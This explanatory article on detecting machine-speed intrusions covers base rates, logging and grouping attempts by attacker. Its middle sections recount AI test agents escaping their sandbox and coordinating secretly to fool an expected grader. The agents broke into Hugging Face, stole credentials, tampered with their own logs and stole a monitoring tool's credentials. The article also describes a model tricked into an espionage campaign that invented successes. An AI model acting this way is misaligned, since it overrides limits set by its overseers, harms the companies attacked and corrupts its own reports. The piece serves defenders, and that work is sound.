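# How to detect machine-speed attacks whose few successes are hidden among thousands of failures

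## Why failed attempts are hard to interpret

An intrusion is the use of a computer system by someone who lacks permission or exceeds it. It can start from a stolen password, a flaw in an internet-facing program, or a carelessly configured server. Intrusion detection means examining records of computer activity for signs of intrusion. Researchers have tried to automate it since about 1980.

AI agents make it much easier to break into a system by trial and error. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses each action based on the result of the last. It can test thousands of paths into a system, losing almost nothing when one fails, and keep going until one works. Nearly all the records it leaves are therefore of failed attempts. The defender has to work out from these failures that an attack is under way, then find the few attempts that succeeded.

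### From records to alerts

Computers keep records of their own activity, which security staff call telemetry. A web server records each page request, with a code that shows whether it delivered the page or refused. An operating system records each login and each program that starts. Network equipment records which address connected to which, and when. Almost all of these records describe ordinary work, and there are too many for people to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) draws on practitioner reports that large companies record tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

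A detector is software that reads telemetry and picks out a small part of it for people to review. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes two common approaches. Signature-based detection compares each record with patterns that known attacks leave behind. Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and flags whatever departs from it. Both produce alerts, which are short notices that something may be wrong. An alert usually contains only basic facts, so an analyst has to check the surrounding records to decide whether it matters. Large organisations employ teams of analysts to do this in a security operations centre.

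*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six rules in one company's detection tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week, and the company also ran other tools. Tuning reduces this volume only up to a point. Scarfone and Mell explain that adjusting a detector to produce fewer false positives (alerts on harmless activity) usually produces more false negatives (missed attacks), and vice versa. Many organisations accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks.

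### What a single failure looks like

An exploratory attack is an intrusion in which the attacker tries many paths without knowing which will work, and learns from each result. An attempt is any action that a defender could record, such as a request, login, connection or command. The success rate is the share of an actor's attempts that achieve their purpose, and it may be tiny in an exploratory attack.

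Individual failures often have innocent causes. A refused login usually means that someone mistyped a password or that a phone still has an old one saved. A request for a missing page usually comes from an old link. A denied permission may come from a nightly script that kept running after an administrator removed its access. Scarfone and Mell give a similar case, in which a person mistypes a computer's address and tries to connect to a machine they have no permission to use. An attacker checking whether that machine responds would leave much the same record. The two attempts differ in intent and in what the same actor did before and afterwards, but a single log line contains neither.

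Signature matching examines one record at a time, so it misses an attack that consists of several events when none of them is a clear sign of attack. Scarfone and Mell made this point in 2007, and Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, still list it among the method's main limits. In an example from Uetz and colleagues, a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic might each deserve no attention, but all three on one machine within a day might mean that malicious software is sending data out. The simplest signature systems also cannot pair a request with its response, so they may detect a suspicious request but not whether the server refused it. This weakness matters more for exploratory attacks than for most others.

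Failed attempts are also common. Scarfone and Mell note that probing is so frequent on the open internet that organisations often look for it mainly on their internal networks. Legitimate AI agents now produce failures too, as when a coding agent guesses a file's location, gets an error and guesses again. Evron reports in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that ordinary agent use on a platform resembles an attack.

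An analyst can therefore reasonably dismiss any one of these events, which can let an attacker make a lot of progress. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, each of the agent's early probes fell below the level at which staff would escalate it, according to a piece for SANS by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the case.

### The arithmetic of persistence

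Suppose that every attempt has the same small chance p of working, and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Someone who gives up after 20 attempts gets in about 1% of the time, while someone who makes 17,600 attempts gets in about 99.98% of the time. The chance passes one half at about 1,400 attempts. The difference comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the chance per attempt stays the same. The 17,600 figure is the approximate number of attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered, according to the company summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most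 of those actions failed. A weakness that was safe enough when attackers gave up early may not be safe against an attacker that keeps trying.

The assumption of independence is the weak point in this calculation, and dropping it can move the answer either way.

An agent learns from failed attempts, which raises its chances of success even if it only remembers which paths failed. If exactly one of 2,000 equally plausible paths works, an attacker that picks at random and forgets each result has a 63% chance of finding it within 2,000 attempts, while one that never repeats a dead path is certain to find it. A real agent does better still, because error messages often contain hints about what to try next. David Mytton, chief executive of Arcjet, made a similar point about the Hugging Face attacker in SC Media, saying it could spend thousands of actions finding out which paths were dead and keep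 working on the others.

However, persistence does not help against targets that have no working path, or none within the attacker's ability. If half of all targets are like that, the 99.98% becomes just under 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%. Many attempts are also near copies of one another, and twenty variations on one bad idea are hardly more likely to succeed than one. Hugging Face sorted its 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster counted as a single independent try, the chance in the example would be about 96%. The formula therefore shows how much repeated attempts can raise the chance of success, but it cannot forecast a particular break-in, because nobody knows p for a real system in advance.

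In theory, the same calculation works for the defender. An attacker who fails 17,600 times gives a detector 17,600 chances to raise an alert. If only one failure in a thousand triggers an alert, the defender still gets about 18, or roughly four a day over an intrusion of four and a half days. But analysts have to find those four among many others. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* found that about 13,800 alerts a day were left for analysts at a US supercomputing centre after automatic blocking had dealt with the easy ones.

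### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, 100 of them hostile. Its detector flags 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore flags 99 hostile events and 9,999 harmless ones, so analysts receive about 10,000 alerts a day, of which about 1% are real.

The share of alerts that are real attacks is the detector's precision. How common attacks are among everything the detector examines (here 1 event in 10,000) is the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

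precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is extremely small. For about half the alerts to be real, f must fall to roughly b times d, or about 1 in 10,000 in this example.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
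| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Improving detection from 99% to a perfect 100% would add one real alert a day and leave the last column almost unchanged.

Most people greatly overestimate how likely an alarm is to be real because they ignore how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a million audit records a day, and two intrusions a day that each touch ten records, so that one record in 50,000 is hostile. Even a detector that flags every hostile record needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-positive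 rate, 58% are real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson wrote that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector far more than the ability to recognise attacks. In the published test results he examined, anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature-based system in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA came close to the required rate, though on simulated traffic.

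Axelsson acknowledged how much of this rested on assumption. He estimated the probabilities himself. His view that staff stop trusting a system once half its alarms are false came from studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment on security staff. He also chose to count ten audit records as one event. This choice matters for exploratory attacks because a defender who groups events by actor before judging them has a different base rate and more evidence in each case.

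He also doubted that hostile activity would grow as fast as the number of records. That assumption is less safe when the attacker is an agent. The Hugging Face case involved about 4,000 hostile events a day. If the million records contain that many instead of 100, the precision of the detector with a 1% false-positive rate rises from 1% to 28%. But this improvement depends on the detector flagging 99% of failed attempts, which it can't do when each one looks like a typing error.

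Two decades later, Ndichu and colleagues call the base-rate constraint a primary driver of alert fatigue, in which analysts see so many false alerts that they begin to miss real ones. Analysts under that pressure write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, or skim the queue by severity score, and such habits discard low-severity failures first. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, concludes that a 99% detection rate means little to an operator unless it is reported with the false-positive rate at the real base rate.

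### Recognising the campaign and finding what worked

Yang and colleagues separate true attacks, which compromised a system or did damage, from attack attempts, which came from real attackers but failed. Axelsson's calculation doesn't make this distinction. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, they traced 27% to attack attempts and 0.01% to true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches with an innocent explanation, and the cause of the rest was unclear. Failed attacks produced about 3,500 alerts for every one from a successful attack. These figures cover only network alerts at one research centre, whose network is unusually open to outsiders, so other organisations will see different proportions.

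The defender therefore has to recognise that many scattered failures come from one actor looking for a way in, and also find the attempts that worked. A large volume of failures makes the first task easier, because each failure adds a little evidence of a campaign, but it makes the second harder. At a success rate of 1 in 2,000, the 17,600 attempts in the earlier example contain about nine successes. These may also look less suspicious than the failures around them, since a login that works produces no error.

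About a month before one break-in at the supercomputing centre, the attacker scanned at least 175 machines, including the later victim, on five separate days. Each scan raised one weak alert, and the five were not enough to draw attention. The day before the break-in, several connection attempts failed. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, the attacker reached a database server where one account had no password. No alert fired in the run-up to the compromise or during it. The first came two minutes later, when the captured server began scanning other machines, and an analyst recognised the incident at 7:11. The incident produced 1,101 alerts, which would be nearly all of the 1,114 that Yang and colleagues count for true attacks in the whole period.

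Confusing the two tasks leads to incomplete repairs. A defender who recognises a campaign and blocks its source may leave the attacker with a stolen password. One who finds a single successful attempt and fixes the weakness it used may not notice that the attacker is still trying others. The second task also seems to take much longer. In two decades of the centre's incident reports, staff discovered about two thirds of successful attacks on the day they began. For the 28 more recent cases with usable dates, working out what had happened took 53 days on average.

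## What recorded attacks by AI agents look like

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best documented case of AI agents breaking into a company. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Both companies have published detailed reports, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' recorded reasoning.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion began

The test was ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use it to obtain a "flag", a secret string that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from the internet and from other agents.

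Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute the attack partly to the exercises. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They estimate that in 30 to 40% of the target programs, the intended flaw cannot be used to reach the flag. Agents that were given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat.

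Agents had behaved like this before. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May on an internal server that supplied their software packages. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights on it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another previously unknown flaw in the same software and were reaching the internet through it.

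On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder on the new server and used a request for help as the folder's name. Other agents found it and replied in the same way. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated grader would check their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI used no such grader, so they could have scored perfectly by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they began looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs that would reveal how it worked.

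In the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face had given a different motive, saying it believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues are probably closer to the truth, since they could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face had to infer it from their actions.

### From a borrowed base to administrator access

Hugging Face's fullest account of the attack against it is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The account divides the attack into two stages.

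In the first stage, the agents acquired a base outside OpenAI from which they launched the rest of the campaign. On 9 July they took over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. The application ran code in short-lived environments that each started from scratch, so the agents had to rebuild their tools and reconnect repeatedly.

The second stage was the intrusion into Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and posted them to the message board. Agents spent the rest of that day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, others got no reply, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

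At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's server return private files when it processed the data. Those files contained credentials for the company's production systems. At around 16:00, another agent ran its own commands on a machine that processed datasets. The agents had full control of one machine by 19:53, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At 22:43, they used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights across several internal clusters, because someone had long ago given a shared account far too many permissions. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first command on one worker to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.

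OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* adds that agents searched the company's Slack for information about their test. Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets, and that they did not alter any public models or packages. The training organisation SANS reports on the page for its course *SEC536* that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell scattered test code from real malicious software.

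Hugging Face's defences were only partly responsible for ending the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those that had been coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process at OpenAI shut them down. Hugging Face had found the intrusion through an AI-assisted review of alerts, and it locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July.

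### What 17,600 actions amount to

Hugging Face reconstructed the 17,600 actions mostly from logs that the agents left on their launchpad. The daily totals that noze lists add up to 17,613. In the table, the average gap is the time the record covers each day divided by that day's number of actions.

| Day in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Share of total | Average gap | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
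| 9 | 3,779 | 21% | 21 seconds | Escaping the test environment, setting up a base |
| 10 | 1,135 | 6% | 76 seconds | Looking for ways in |
| 11 | 7,677 | 44% | 11 seconds | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22% | 22 seconds | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | 6% | 45 seconds | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

These rates are lower than "machine speed" suggests. Even on the busiest day, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds, which one busy person using a website could match. The average can hide bursts, and one action can set off many network requests. But a defender looking only for a flood of traffic could easily have missed this activity.

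Dividing the known successes by the total of 17,600 actions would not give a valid success rate. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test* warns against treating them all as attempts on Hugging Face, since the 4,914 actions of the first two days ran elsewhere. That leaves about 12,700 from 11 July onwards, some of which also happened where Hugging Face could not see them. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company corrected its wording on duration for much the same reason, because the campaign lasted about four and a half days but was inside its systems for only about two and a half.

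The agents also took more actions than the 17,600 recovered. Swarm traces describes chains of shortened web links that the agents had used to move code around, from which the researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face told the researchers that these duplicated code it already knew about. A piece of code is not the same unit as an action, so the two figures cannot be added or compared directly.

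Hugging Face described the path that worked as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones", and said its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Hugging Face has some reason to stress how hard the break-in was to see, but it also admitted, according to noze's summary, that several of its security tools produced signals and that it failed to raise their priority and connect them at the time.

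In this attack, the volume of attempts rose after the first success. Wijk and colleagues found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part before one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's files. The share then rose to over 90%. Much of the surge on 11 July therefore came from agents that already had a way in and were trying to get further. For defenders, a sudden increase in failures may mean that an earlier attempt has already succeeded.

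### One agent or 700

Hugging Face's July timeline described a single autonomous agent that used a combination of OpenAI models. The agent rebuilt its tools in every new sandbox, changed channels when one closed, and kept returning to old leads.

Wijk and colleagues corrected this a month later. They found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

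The figure of 700 is well supported but approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. They traced a random sample of 100 board messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could not read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say that the model made errors they were slow to catch, and that they cannot rule out deception. OpenAI also had the right to redact their report, although they state that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions.

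Many agents reading the same notes probably accounted for much of what had looked like one attacker's excellent memory. The correction matters for defence because cutting off one session would have achieved little while the others had the same credentials and instructions. The agents also divided the work. Some specialised in one part of Hugging Face's systems, while a few assigned tasks and discouraged duplicated effort. The resulting traffic could look like many unrelated visitors or one very busy one, depending on how the defender grouped it.

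### How the agents failed

The agents' transcripts show several kinds of failure, including ordinary denials of access. One agent tried to reach the internet directly, was blocked by OpenAI's network controls, and got around them through the package server. Another took a credential from a Hugging Face worker and could read details of the machine it was on, but Hugging Face's access rules blocked its broader requests.

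Other failures came from mistaken beliefs. The whole campaign rested on one about a grader. The agent that coordinated much of the early cheating also hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the test programs, so it sent other agents to look for a link. They found none, and the coordinating agent appeared to lose interest. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen keys, one agent took the resulting error as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

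Failures of this second kind may help a defender, because they produce activity that makes no sense as a way to reach anything valuable, but they also make the attacker's aims hard to guess. Someone watching agents search the company's network for a connection to a test that ran elsewhere would have had little chance of working out why.

Results varied enormously among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched on similar exercises. Most never found the board, and very few took the decisive steps. One agent found both the credentials and the way to read files, and another was the first known to run commands inside Hugging Face. The agents had different tasks and budgets, and they copied one another's discoveries once the board existed, so the record can't be used to estimate how often an agent working alone would have got in. But it does show that one rare success can be enough for hundreds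 of agents, which is worse for the defender than the independent attempts assumed in the earlier arithmetic.

### Two attacks with people in charge

No human directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. SANS relays the claim that this was the first publicly documented attack of its kind. People directed the agents in two other well-known attacks, and criminals and spies may be more likely to use that approach.

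In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described the earlier case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude models to spy on other organisations. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It persuaded Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security firm, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The attackers broke into only a few of the targets.

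In this campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Many accounts say it made thousands per second, an error that also appeared in Anthropic's first announcement and that the company later corrected. The difference is large for a defender, because a basic traffic limit could catch thousands of requests per second against one website. If an attacker made three requests per second and spread them evenly over 30 targets, each target would receive one every ten seconds, about the same as the average on the busiest day at Hugging Face.

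Claude also sometimes reported false successes, such as credentials that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its findings, which slowed them down. These false reports can also mislead investigators, because an agent's own log may list break-ins that never happened. SANS makes a similar point about the Hugging Face case, where the attacker left partly invented evidence.

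In the other case, Unit 42, the research and response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an extortion attack in 2026. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a human attacker who left the execution to AI agents and used more than 50 known techniques. The intrusion took less than ten hours, according to SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network*, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would normally need about two weeks. The agents got in through a public interface meant for other programs, mapped the company's internal services and stole cloud credentials. They did not need to exploit any previously unknown flaws.

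eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* quotes Unit 42's description of agents that "monitored, evaluated, acted and re-planned in real time". The attacker even had one of them write an 80-page report on the security weaknesses it had used. Some caution is in order here, since part of the story about AI came from the attacker during ransom negotiations, and a criminal might exaggerate to frighten a victim into paying. The two-week comparison is also an estimate: nobody had a human team attack the same network.

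### Whether any of this is new

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, objects that attackers have automated their work since the Morris worm and that basic defences still work. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in November 1988, could break into other computers in a few ways, including by exploiting two software flaws and trying a list of likely passwords. It tried these methods on every machine it could find and copied itself onward from each one it entered.

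He is right that neither high volume nor speed is new. Simple scanning and password-guessing programs can make more attempts in an hour than Hugging Face recovered from its whole intrusion. Most of the techniques are old too. Hugging Face said that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses, which included overly broad access rights and credentials that stayed valid too long. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the operator's speed and autonomy as the new part, and recommends familiar remedies such as limiting what each account can do.

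The one important exception to the claim about techniques is that the OpenAI agents found and used several previously unknown flaws in the package server. Installing patches promptly does not protect against a flaw that nobody has reported, but stricter isolation of the test environment, which is also a basic defence, might have helped.

The objection is weakest on how an attacker chooses what to do next. The Morris worm could try only the methods its author had written into it. If they all failed on one machine, it tried the same methods on other machines. Later tools do adjust to results, but usually within one narrow setting, such as a single program or login page. The agents at Hugging Face used the result of each attempt to choose the next across very different kinds of system. They went from a package server to a public website, a data-processing service, cloud accounts, a private network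 and code repositories. They used what they found in one system to get into the next. For example, they joined the company's private network with stolen credentials, which got them past the network restrictions protecting its source code.

Skilled human attackers have always worked like this, but it now takes less skilled time. A person gets tired or moves on to an easier victim after forty dead ends. It is hard to say how far the change has spread. The agents at Hugging Face had unusual advantages, including a model trained for persistence and hundreds of copies working together. The attacker in Unit 42's case seems to have achieved something similar with far less, though the network's defences may have been poor.

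Basic defences still work against such an attacker, but each one blocks only some paths of attack. In Unit 42's case, the agents tried to plant hidden access in the files that configured the company's cloud systems, but a routine rule against unapproved changes to those files stopped them. They then used the stolen cloud credentials to run the company's own AI services for further malicious work.

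## Recording failures and grouping them by attacker

Every failed attempt can leave a record, but these records help only if the defender keeps them and can tell which ones came from the same attacker. Many systems discard records of failures by default, and when an attacker works through other people's machines, the records seem to come from many unrelated visitors.

### What to record

Six kinds of failure matter most for exploratory attacks.

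| Failure | Why the record is often missing | Detail worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Denied permission | Linux and Windows do not log most refused file access until an administrator turns on auditing | The exact file or action requested |
| Failed login | Most systems log these, but some applications keep only a running count | The account name, and whether that account exists |
| Refused connection | Firewalls often drop traffic without logging it, because there is so much | The machine and service the visitor wanted |
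| Rejected input | Applications may log a general error code without the reason | Which check rejected the input, and a short fingerprint of it |
| Crashed process | Another program restarts it automatically, and its temporary files disappear | What it was processing when it crashed |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Many organisations log incoming traffic more carefully than outgoing | The program that tried to connect |

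Each record also needs the time, the identity behind the attempt, its source, its target, the error and the size of the response. Clocks on different machines have to agree so that defenders can put the records in order. For identity, a hash of the credential is safer to log than the credential itself, because an attacker who got into the log could use any working passwords stored there. Response size later helps the defender find successes. Error messages are usually short and alike, so one long response among thousands of short ones may come from the attempt that worked.

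Recording only failures is not enough to find the few successes. Elastic, a company that sells log-search and security software, points out that the agents at Hugging Face first tried to make the dataset service fetch data from an internal cloud address. The service refused because the address was not on its list of permitted ones. The malicious dataset that later succeeded used the feature that previews a dataset's first rows. A log of rejected inputs would contain the refusals but not the successful read, because the service handled it like any other preview.

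Elastic recommends collecting records of program starts and domain name lookups, and audit logs from cloud accounts and from Kubernetes, the software that ran programs across Hugging Face's clusters. The list is sensible, but nearly every item corresponds to a product feature. Elastic demonstrated its alert-grouping tool on a replay built from public reports and mock data, so we can't judge from it how many false alarms the tool would raise on a real network.

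A company that runs its own AI agents can record more. Forrester, a consultancy, recommends capturing each agent's model, prompt and goal, the tools and credentials it used, its intermediate decisions, the network paths it took and its external effects.

The attacker must not be able to alter these records. Swarm traces describes agents trying to delete evidence of their work. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to tamper with their own message logs, although none of the attempts it observed changed the copies that its graders and monitors read. On 19 July, agents stole credentials belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A machine should therefore send its records elsewhere as it produces them, using an account that can add records but not delete them.

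### How long to keep it

SC Media reported that OpenAI was using AI to help search more than 7 billion log records. Assuming 500 bytes per record, they come to 3.5 terabytes and would fit on one large disk. At that size, a company that records 10 billion events a day, the low end of the range that Ndichu and colleagues gave, adds 5 terabytes daily, or about 600 terabytes in four months. Keeping the data quickly searchable costs far more than the disks, so organisations look for data to throw away.

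Sampling records saves money but is likely to miss the few successes. If a defender keeps one record in 100 at random, about 176 of 17,600 attempts remain, which may be enough to recognise a campaign. But if about nine attempts succeeded, as in the earlier example, the chance that the sample includes even one success is only about 9%. A defender who keeps only daily totals of failures per address cannot regroup those failures by credential months later.

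Keeping records for four months is not excessive. The first file that OpenAI's agents are known to have written to the company's package server dates from 20 April 2026, 90 days before the alert that started its response. In September, an outside researcher found signs of other activity from 13 May. A company that deletes all its records after 30 days would have lost the evidence of both.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the fields listed above for every failure for at least six months, and delete bulky content such as complete requests much sooner. Successful actions are too numerous to keep in full for that long, but the defender can keep those that share a credential, target or program with recent failures. This is a judgement based on a few cases, and a company with strict privacy duties might have to keep less.

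### Why the source address is a poor grouping key

A grouping key is the attribute a defender uses to assign attempts to one actor. The source address, the network address a request came from, is the obvious choice because nearly every network record has one. It works well against someone who scans from a single rented server.

Grouping failures by address works badly against an attacker with disposable machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions spread across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", while the channel that controlled them moved between public services. Grouping by address would have split this activity into many small pieces.

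Some requests came from machines the agents did not control. According to Swarm traces, the agents could at first only load web pages, so they put code into web links and had a public screenshot service open them. The service ran the code in its own browser and sent back a picture of the result. A website receiving these requests would have recorded a visit from a screenshot service that also had many innocent users. Blocking the service's address would have inconvenienced those users, and the agents could have switched to another relay.

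The address was even less useful inside Hugging Face. OpenAI says that a script on the captured workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there, so both ends of the traffic belonged to Hugging Face.

### Other grouping keys

Every alternative makes the same two kinds of mistake, joining actors who are unrelated and separating records that belong to one actor.

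| Grouping key | Wrongly joins | Wrongly separates |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A thief and the rightful owner, or every job that shares an account | An attacker with many stolen or newly created credentials |
| Target | All visitors to a popular service | An attacker who moves between systems |
| Workload (the job or program that acted) | All customers whose data one program processes | An attacker who restarts in fresh sandboxes |
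| Connection fingerprint | Everyone using the same software | An attacker who changes tools or goes through a relay |
| Shared code or encoding | Unrelated people using the same public tool | Copies of one script packed in different ways |
| Timing | Unrelated jobs that run on the hour | Agents that work at different speeds |

Credentials are usually a better key for grouping than addresses, because an attacker has to steal or create each one. A single credential used from several addresses is also suspicious, and Elastic has a rule to detect this. But the July attack shows that grouping by credential can also split one attacker into several or mix an attacker with ordinary users. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in one public dataset, which would have made them look like 14 users. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the package server, so the records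 of misbehaving agents and ordinary jobs had the same name on them. When OpenAI stopped issuing that credential to new jobs in early July, the agents began leaving messages through a route that needed no login (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

A connection fingerprint is a summary of the options a program offers when it opens an encrypted connection. It can identify the software even when the address changes. In the screenshot case, though, the connection to the website would have carried the fingerprint of the screenshot service's browser.

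Outside researchers' best lead was shared code. The Swarm traces investigation began with a dozen shortened links, each holding a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. One chain assembled into a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's package server, which tied both chains to the attack. The agents had packed their code in hundreds of formats, some with several layers of compression and encryption, and the keys to some of it were in other chains. Grouping the code by its decoded content kept the campaign together, whereas grouping by outer format would have split it into hundreds. However, the decoding took about two weeks and happened two months after the attack.

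Timing can reveal activity that the other keys miss. A worker that asks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day at nearly constant intervals. Harmless software also checks for updates at fixed intervals, so regularity alone proves little. It is more suspicious when many apparently separate visitors start or stop together, as a large share of the agents did on 12 July.

A defender can combine keys by joining any two records that share an unusual value, but the number of pairs makes false links likely. Among 10,000 failures there are n(n − 1)/2, or about 50 million, pairs. If two unrelated records match by chance only once in a million pairs, about 50 links will be false. Links also form chains. If one record shares a credential with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, all three are grouped together, and longer chains can group many of the company's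 customers as one attacker. Rare values, such as an unusual piece of code, therefore deserve much more weight than common ones.

### Judging actors instead of events

Grouping records by attacker changes the base-rate problem because the detector judges a smaller number of larger units. Without grouping, if 4,000 of a day's million records come from one attacker and each looks exactly like an innocent failure, a detector that flags 0.1% of all records produces about 1,000 alerts, of which about four are real.

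Now suppose the same records belong to 10,000 actors, one of them hostile. If the detector flags the hostile actor and, wrongly, 0.1% of the rest, it produces about 11 alerts a day, one of them real. A small team can investigate 11 cases properly.

Grouping improves detection in the example because the detector can judge thousands of the hostile actor's attempts together and recognise a pattern that no single attempt contains. It helps even though hostile actors are rarer than hostile records, at 1 in 10,000 compared with 1 in 250. The example assumes that the detector recognises this pattern. If it judged actors no better than single records, it would find the hostile actor only once in a thousand tries, and grouping would have made things worse.

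Grouping failures by the wrong key can hide the attacker completely. If the key splits the attacker into 4,000 apparent visitors with one failure each, none of them looks suspicious. If it merges the attacker into a busy shared account, the extra failures can also go unnoticed. An account that normally has 20,000 failures a day, and often varies by a fifth, could absorb another 4,000 without anyone noticing. Making the detector more sensitive doesn't fix a bad key. A defender who relies on one grouping may have only one good chance to notice the attack, instead of the thousands of poor chances that come from judging each event separately.

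Judging the same records under several keys gives some protection if one key splits up the attacker's records. At the same false-positive rate, five keys with 10,000 groups each would produce at most about 50 false alerts a day, still far below 1,000. The keys are not independent, however, because moving to a fresh sandbox can change the address, workload and connection fingerprint all at once. If each key had an even chance of keeping the attacker's records together, all five would therefore fail more often than the roughly 3% expected of independent keys. A second key is most useful when the attacker has to do something different to defeat it.

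The defender also has to decide what counts as one actor. Roughly 700 agents took part in the July attack. Because they shared credentials and instructions, it would have been right to treat them as one actor for detection, but an investigator trying to learn which agent did what would need to separate them.

### What three parties can see

The target, the owner of the machines an attack comes from, and the company running the model each hold different records.

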